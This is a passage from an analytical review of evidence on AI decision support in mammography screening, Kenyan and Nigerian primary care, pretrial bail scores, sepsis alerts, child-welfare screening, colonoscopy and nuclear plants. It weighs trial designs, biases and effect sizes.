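The margin also involves a judgment about what radiologists' time is worth, and Lång and colleagues considered both workload and interval cancers when they set it. For every 100,000 women, the AI-supported method saved about 92,000 readings, and the margin allowed up to about 35 more interval cancers in return. The trial's best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, so the trade looks good, but a programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have insisted on a tighter margin.

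In MASAI, radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but the trial cannot show complementarity because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. In earlier studies of stored scans, the same version of the software gave 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 45% of interval cancers, a score of 10. Recalling every woman with that score would have meant about 5,300 recalls in MASAI's AI group instead of 1,110. The radiologists therefore avoided many needless recalls, but software with a stricter cut-off might have avoided some of them too.

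The trial also tested several changes at once, so the scores, the marks on the scans and the instruction about the top 1% could each have helped radiologists find more cancers. Hospitals that adopt only the scoring, to save work, may not get the same results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* is a non-randomised study of AI use in Germany's national screening programme.

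### AI Consult and the clinical record

MASAI used AI to reduce human checking, whereas Penda Health in Kenya used it to add a check. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews the record whenever a clinician moves on from one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication. It responds with green, yellow or red, and only red interrupts the clinician.

Much of the work was deciding what should trigger a red alert. Penda wrote definitions and examples of each colour into the instructions for the language model, GPT-4o. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early testing, the model also gave red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also added a green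 tick, meaning no concern, after finding that clinicians were waiting in case an alert was coming.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The panel found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

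The doctors on the panel often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement affects both groups, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

A bias in what the panel could see would be more serious. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. The panel could not tell whether clinicians with the tool asked more questions or wrote down more of the answers, because it read only the records.

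The study also measured the effect of more than the software alone. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. It also ran the tool silently for the other clinicians, to show what this share would have been without alerts. The share started at 35–40% in both groups, so at first the alerts were barely changing what clinicians did.

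Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, and appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others. It also told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reductions of 16% and 13% come from this later period. A clinic that installed similar software without the coaching might get a result closer to the first month's.

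Some clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some mistakes before the tool could point them out. The share of visits in which the model's *first* response on at least one part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it.

The effect on patients was less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, although the doctors who rated the visits knew nothing about the tool.

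### Whether the patients got better

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to measure patient outcomes, enrolling 9,691 people at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that each of the 103 clinicians was randomly assigned to work with or without the tool for all their patients. Randomising individual patients would have made the analysis simpler, but clinicians could then have used what they learned from the tool when treating patients assigned to care without it.

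Research assistants telephoned each patient on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI, and a third decided if they disagreed.

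Process measures were again better with the tool. In the panel's review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Clinicians with the tool also spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

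More specific measures of good care did not improve detectably. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the right antibiotic treatment (or none, if none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked with the tool and 5.5% without it. The fever comparison covers only 315 patients, so it could miss a real improvement. Still, these results give some reason to doubt that care improved as much as the ratings did.

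On the main outcome, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw figures seem to show a slight harm, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 seems to show a moderate benefit. When failures are this rare, that ratio means roughly 23% fewer of them with the tool.

The most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse. This can even reverse a result, as a hypothetical example with two clinics shows.

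| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, failures | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics, failures | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

In this example, the tool prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because more of its patients attend clinic B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The adjusted odds ratio avoids it by allowing for differences between clinics and between clinicians. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

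The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had no effect. The estimate is equivalent to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few tools could be expected to halve it. The result rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one, which would be well worth 4 cents a visit.

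MASAI's main result is numerically similar, with a ratio of 0.88 and an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. If the Kenyan trial had used a non-inferiority design with a 20% margin, AI Consult would have passed by more than the Swedish software did. People read MASAI's result as a success and AI Consult's as a disappointment because the tools have different purposes. The Swedish software only had to do no worse, because it removed almost half of the radiologists' readings, whereas AI Consult has to improve something to justify adding a step to each visit.

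Clinicians also left much of the tool's advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, yet it thought 716 of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had acted on some or all of it and the panel still found fault with their response. For example, a clinician might remove an unsuitable drug but not order the test that the alert also recommended. Partial responses like this could help explain why the records improved more clearly than the patients' health, though the trial did not test this.

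### Seeing the patient or reading the notes

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better record means better care in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then wrote a second version after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

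This design removes most of the noise from comparing different patients, because each patient has one plan with AI and one without. The physician judging the plans has also examined the patient, and so can notice symptoms that the health worker never wrote down and that a reviewer of the notes would miss. However, the study can't show whether the AI improved patients' outcomes. It also had no group that revised its plans without advice, so any improvement could have come partly from a second look.

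Across 660 patients, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans and the prescription in 54% after receiving the model's advice. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. At the end, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by about 1 percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that omitted a needed drug fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

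Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the physicians had judged the plans very harmful or seen a large change between the two versions. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often recommended doing more for them, and the academic doctors valued this more than the physicians did. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and may have been considering long-term risks. The physicians may instead have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

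To check the advice without relying on anyone's opinion, researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The model's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. About 11% of the assessed patients had anaemia, so giving those 27 tests to patients chosen at random would have found more cases. The advice had no detectable effect on how often patients would have received the wrong treatment for the three conditions.

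The main weakness seems to have been how health workers chose among the model's suggestions. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers accepted 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they were hardly better than chance at telling them apart. These figures depend on treating the physician's plan as correct, which it sometimes wasn't, and on another language model's sorting of the recommendations.

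Poor information was also part of the problem. The model's advice on tests improved when the researchers gave it the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The improvements in Kenya may still be real despite the Nigerian results. Penda's tool used colours to separate serious concerns from minor ones, and in the first study Penda's clinicians had weeks of coaching. But in both Kenyan studies, the doctors who judged diagnoses and treatment plans worked from written records, as the academic doctors in Kano did. The Kenyan trial's ratings may therefore be too favourable, which would fit its uncertain effect on treatment failure.

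### Judges and a risk score

In court, researchers can only partly observe even the outcome. When someone is arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score meant to help with this decision, is much simpler than a language model. A fixed formula uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

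*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the county tested the score. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and gave the judge the score only for even-numbered ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
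|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with it from 70% of cases to about 75%. Judges required cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the score, while following the score alone would have meant cash bail in more than a third.

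To test whether the decisions improved, the researchers defined two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have done neither if released. The second kind cannot be observed directly, since once a judge has required bail, nobody can find out what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

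Random assignment solves the problem when comparing judges' decisions with and without the score. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number, N, would cause no trouble if released. N should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. Without the score, the judge releases 60 harmless defendants and 15 who go on to cause trouble. With it, he releases 62 harmless defendants and 13 who cause trouble. The number he needlessly required bail from falls from N − 60 to N − 62, a drop of about 2 whatever the value of N. He also wrongly released 2 fewer defendants, so he made about 4 fewer mistakes in total.

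In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges made mistakes at essentially the same rate whether or not they saw the score.

Comparing judges with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case, but it did produce a recommendation for every defendant. In 659 of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, the judge's decision matched the recommendation, so both would have made the same mistakes. In another 195, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and court records show what happened next. In the remaining 89, the judge required bail and the score recommended release. The researchers can find the worst and best possible results for the score by assuming first that all 89 defendants would have caused trouble if released, and then that none would. Their own method narrows this range by also using the cases in which the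 judge saw the score.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, the score alone made more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It was too strict, and following it would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested a language model in place of the judges, and it also did worse than they did. That experiment dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

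The judges in Dane County were more accurate than the algorithm, which usually makes it more likely that the two together will outperform either alone. But seeing the algorithm's score did not make the judges more accurate. They did change some decisions, so the corrections and the new mistakes must have roughly cancelled out. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis mainly as an illustration of their method, and the final data could change the result.

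Their definition of a mistake also ignores whether bail would have prevented a crime. It treats bail as the right decision for anyone who would have committed one if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides defendants into four types. Some would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did, and some would be arrested again regardless. Bail would prevent a crime by the third type and lead to one by the fourth. An ordinary risk score only predicts what happens after release, so it cannot separate the people whom bail would stop from those it would not.

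They applied this idea to a similar trial of the same score in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much stricter than the score. When the score recommended release, the judges released about 20% of defendants if they could not see the recommendation and 28% if they could.

Whether that change is an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. The more harm Imai and colleagues assumed, the more often their calculation favoured the decisions made with the score. When they assumed little harm, it could favour the judges' stricter unaided decisions or be inconclusive. The calculation also requires an assumption that the Dane County comparison did not. To estimate how bail affects each type of defendant, the researchers must compare similar people who received different decisions, and this works only if they know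 everything that influenced the judge. In Utah they had the files the judges read, including the police officer's account of each arrest, which makes the assumption more believable than it would be after a live hearing.

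## Records of systems in daily use: overrides, fading use and loss of skill

Researchers set the rules of a trial, which usually ends after some months. In ordinary use, staff decide how much attention to give a tool, its maker updates the software, and unplanned faults occur. Hospitals and public agencies record much of this as they work, often over hundreds of thousands of cases. Their records can show how use changes over time and how people respond to a real malfunction.

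Running an AI on live cases can expose a problem before anyone acts on its advice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored scans from the UK's National Health Service. The AI caught 54% of cancers, and the first radiologist to read each scan caught 44%. The researchers then ran the AI silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The new cases differed enough from the stored scans that the AI's cut-off for marking a scan as suspicious needed resetting.

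The weakness of such records is that nobody assigns the AI at random. A doctor who consults it only about her hardest patients will probably have worse results with it than without it, even if it helps with every one. If she uses it only for routine cases, the comparison is biased in the AI's favor.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, a study of Germany's breast screening programme, had this problem on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each radiologist chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI support from Vara, a German company whose staff co-wrote the study. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used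 the software.

The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal". It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the scans unaided, and an alert appeared only if she judged them clear, marking the suspicious area and prompting her to reconsider.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for the safety net, and radiologists saw an alert for the 2,233 they had judged clear. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. The paper counts these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, but 204 is an upper limit because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and it takes two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

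The two groups were harder to compare because some radiologists worked quickly through the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to share marks with colleagues who also used it. Because of this switching, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

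This difference matters because radiologists found cancer in about 14 per 1,000 women without the tag and 0.2 per 1,000 with it. If the AI had made no difference, the mix of women in each group would still have produced detection rates of about 5.9 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.7 in the other.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers expected from the mix alone | 5.9 | 6.7 |
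| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for tests, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

To adjust for the choice, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then weighted each examination by its probability of being in the other group. For example, if a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of 100 similar examinations, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so the total weight in each group is 9. If the pair used the AI for 50 of the 100, the total in each group is 25. Most of the evidence therefore comes from radiologists who worked both with and without the AI.

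After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). In the raw figures, many more women were recalled for tests with the AI, but after adjustment slightly fewer were, presumably because radiologists who recall a lot of women also used the AI more.

The adjusted figures could still be wrong if the method did not remove all the bias. A placebo test, where the true effect was zero, gave an estimate of 0.8%. But the interval around that estimate ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to explain much of the gain. The MASAI trial is better evidence that AI support can raise detection because it used random assignment.

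More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its adjusted rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

The "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have had about 36. The difference may mean nothing, because the numbers are small and the radiologists had chosen which examinations to read with the AI. It could also mean that the tag made them look less carefully. Even so, the 16 cancers that may have been missed are far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net alerts.

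### Two sepsis alarms

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely. Two of these systems have become standard examples, one of failure and one of success, though the evidence for the success is weaker than it looks.

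The first came from Epic, which sells electronic record systems. Researchers often score such models by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found a value of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

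*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a test in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would give 33 correct alerts and about 240 false ones, and would miss 67 patients.

The gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's may exist partly because the model relied on clues from the clinicians it was supposed to warn. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the order appears in the record. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A warning is of little use to a doctor who has already started to act. At one large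 health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, which was partly a reasonable response to so many false alarms.

The second system, TREWS, came from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, and at clinicians' request, one hospital's version alerted only after a sign of organ trouble. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases across 469,419 visits to five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The figure for older alert rules was below 20%.

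Patients also did better when staff responded quickly. In a study of more than 590,000 visits, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. This was a cohort study, though some later articles call it a trial. It compared alerts that got a prompt response with alerts that did not, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Staff may respond fastest when the sepsis is obvious and the treatment simple, and slowest when a patient has several other illnesses or the ward is overwhelmed. Researchers can adjust for recorded illnesses, but it is harder to tell from the record that a ward was overwhelmed.

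Randomised evidence is still scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had measured what happened to care or patients. One was a trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group.

Epic has since replaced its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found values between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. The new version still produced many alerts, and most were false, which is hard to avoid when a condition is uncommon. If 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags 15% of the other patients, only one in seven of its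 alerts is correct.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault introduced errors into advice about real families. Researchers had planted errors in simulated cases, but doing so with real families would be unethical.

In August 2016 the county began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The score came from two statistical models. One predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from the home, and the other whether someone would report the child again. If the first model's score was 18 or more, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

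The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what staff should have seen and compared it with what they did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced.

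Staff made their best decisions when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff also investigated families who should have had the mandatory mark at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

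Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Setting aside a mark required a supervisor's approval, yet staff did so for 43% of the wrong marks and up to a third of the correct ones. Setting aside a correct mark can be reasonable, because the score covers only risk and a worker may know, for example, that a colleague visited the family last month.

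The data cannot show that the staff spotted the errors. Staff who paid little attention to the score and judged each family from the telephone call and the county's files would have produced much the same pattern. The staff did not ignore the score altogether, though. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the score was introduced, but among families whom a correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

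Either way, families with badly understated scores were safer because a person made the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this worked because staff could still open the original files, where the family's history was correct, and had learned to do the job before the score existed. The score also came without an explanation. An explanation that listed the faulty inputs might have exposed the error, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the files. It is unknown whether people who had only ever worked with the score would have done as well.

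### Less use as the shift goes on

Human review and AI advice help only while people keep using the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week study of SHAKED, an adviser built from several language models, in a busy hospital emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%.

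At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but hours worked are a poor measure of it. Emergency departments often fill up during the day, so a doctor late in her shift may be busier as well as more tired. She may also be finishing with patients she has already consulted the tool about. Nor does fatigue within a shift obviously explain the fall from week to week, since doctors start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool was not worth the time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* attributes poor uptake of AI in acute care to a lack of trust, disrupted work routines and too many alerts.

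Falling use is not necessarily under-reliance. The odds that doctors would use SHAKED were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, so they may have kept it for the cases where they found it most useful. It would be worrying if they had instead stopped opening it in the cases where they were most likely to make a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to run the tool silently on the patients for whom nobody opened it and count the errors it would have caught, as Penda did with AI Consult.

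### Detection after the AI is switched off

The opposite concern is that people who use a tool constantly will do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

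Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 installed an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

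| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

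The last row of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues take the figures as a warning that earlier trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because doctors who are used to it may do worse in the examinations done without it for comparison. But the drop even with the AI on makes the result harder to interpret, since detection would also fall in both groups if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

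The patients may have changed partway through the study, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The reason for the examination is missing for more than a third of the patients, so adjustment cannot fully correct for such a change. A heavier workload might also have made doctors hurry. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spend looking as they draw the camera out.

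Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as tends to happen when a high figure is partly luck. Most of the change came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

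If the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and it would be odd for them to lose their skill in three months. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the AI's usual marks did not appear. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was marking growths. Lapses of attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but they would be no better for patients examined without the AI.

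Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a prospective trial in which doctors became neither better nor worse. A search for direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in general, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only the Polish study. Meanwhile, the case for leaving the AI switched on has grown stronger. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose at 42 randomly selected facilities that received an AI device, among both strong and weak doctors.

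Some people doubt that the loss of unaided skill matters if the AI is always available. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they rarely need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. The comparison works for a skill that people need only as a fallback, but less well for judgment, because a doctor who supervises an AI needs her own judgment every day to notice its mistakes. The Allegheny staff could make up for a faulty score because they knew how to work without one.

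### Nuclear power

Developers of AI for nuclear power mostly propose using it to advise engineers and operators, who would keep control of the plant. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes one such system, AROMA-GPT, which combines a language model with physics software and a store of technical documents. It would report the reactor's condition to control-room operators and suggest what to do next. Its developer, Zavier Ndum Ndum, also wants related tools to find technical information for engineers, help with design studies and safety analysis, and support operator training.

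He names three concerns about using AI in such work: safety, trust, and faithfulness to how reactors really behave. A language model can produce a fluent recommendation that is physically wrong, so his design ties the model's advice to reactor physics and leaves the decision to a person. In the control room, that person may have only minutes to judge the advice. An engineer reviewing a safety analysis has more time, but an omission may do no visible harm for years, so she gets little feedback to teach her when to doubt the tool.

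AROMA-GPT has no operating record. Ndum tested it on a digital twin, a computer model that follows the changing state of a reactor, partly because many of the advanced reactors it is meant for do not exist yet. Texas A&M University gives no figures for how often its advice was right or whether operators made better decisions with it. A simulator can present dangerous faults that no one would create in a real plant, but it is less suited to showing whether operators still consult the adviser at the end of a night shift, or how well they run the plant without it after several years.

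Ordinary operation would be slow to provide the missing evidence. The German radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts in 20 months, enough to count how often a second look found a cancer. Serious reactor faults are far too rare for such a count, so even a long record without accidents would provide little evidence of how operators would respond to bad advice during a serious fault.

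## Experiments on trust: what changes after people see an AI succeed or fail

Records of daily use may show that doctors stopped opening a tool, but they rarely show whether the doctors stopped because they had seen it fail. In an experiment, researchers can control what people see an AI do and then measure how their trust and behaviour change.

### Measuring trust by questionnaire and by behaviour

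People's answers to a trust questionnaire depend on when they fill it in and what it asks about. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review for the nuclear industry, describes a model that divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload. Learned trust is trust in a particular system, based first on its reputation and later on experience with it.

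Behavioural measures come from logs of what people do. Researchers record whether an operator switches automation on unprompted (delegation) or after the system suggests it (compliance). They also record how long she leaves it on, how often she overrides it and how quickly she responds to its alerts.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, used both kinds of measure with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator handled four tasks at once on a computer and could turn on automation for any of them. The automation was about 70% accurate in two of the five-minute trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators answered questions about their trust in technology at the start, and about their trust in this automation after each trial.

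The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% accuracy as at 90%, and neither questionnaire predicted how much an aviator used it. Their use depended more on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also complied with prompts more often when their workload was high.

With only 17 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a link between general trust and use only if the correlation was about 0.6 or higher. Five minutes of juggling four tasks may also be too short for people to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. Using the automation equally in both cases was not necessarily a mistake, because aviators scored higher overall when they used it more.

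*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. But clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A trust questionnaire may therefore predict how much AI advice a clinician accepts, but not whether that advice is right.

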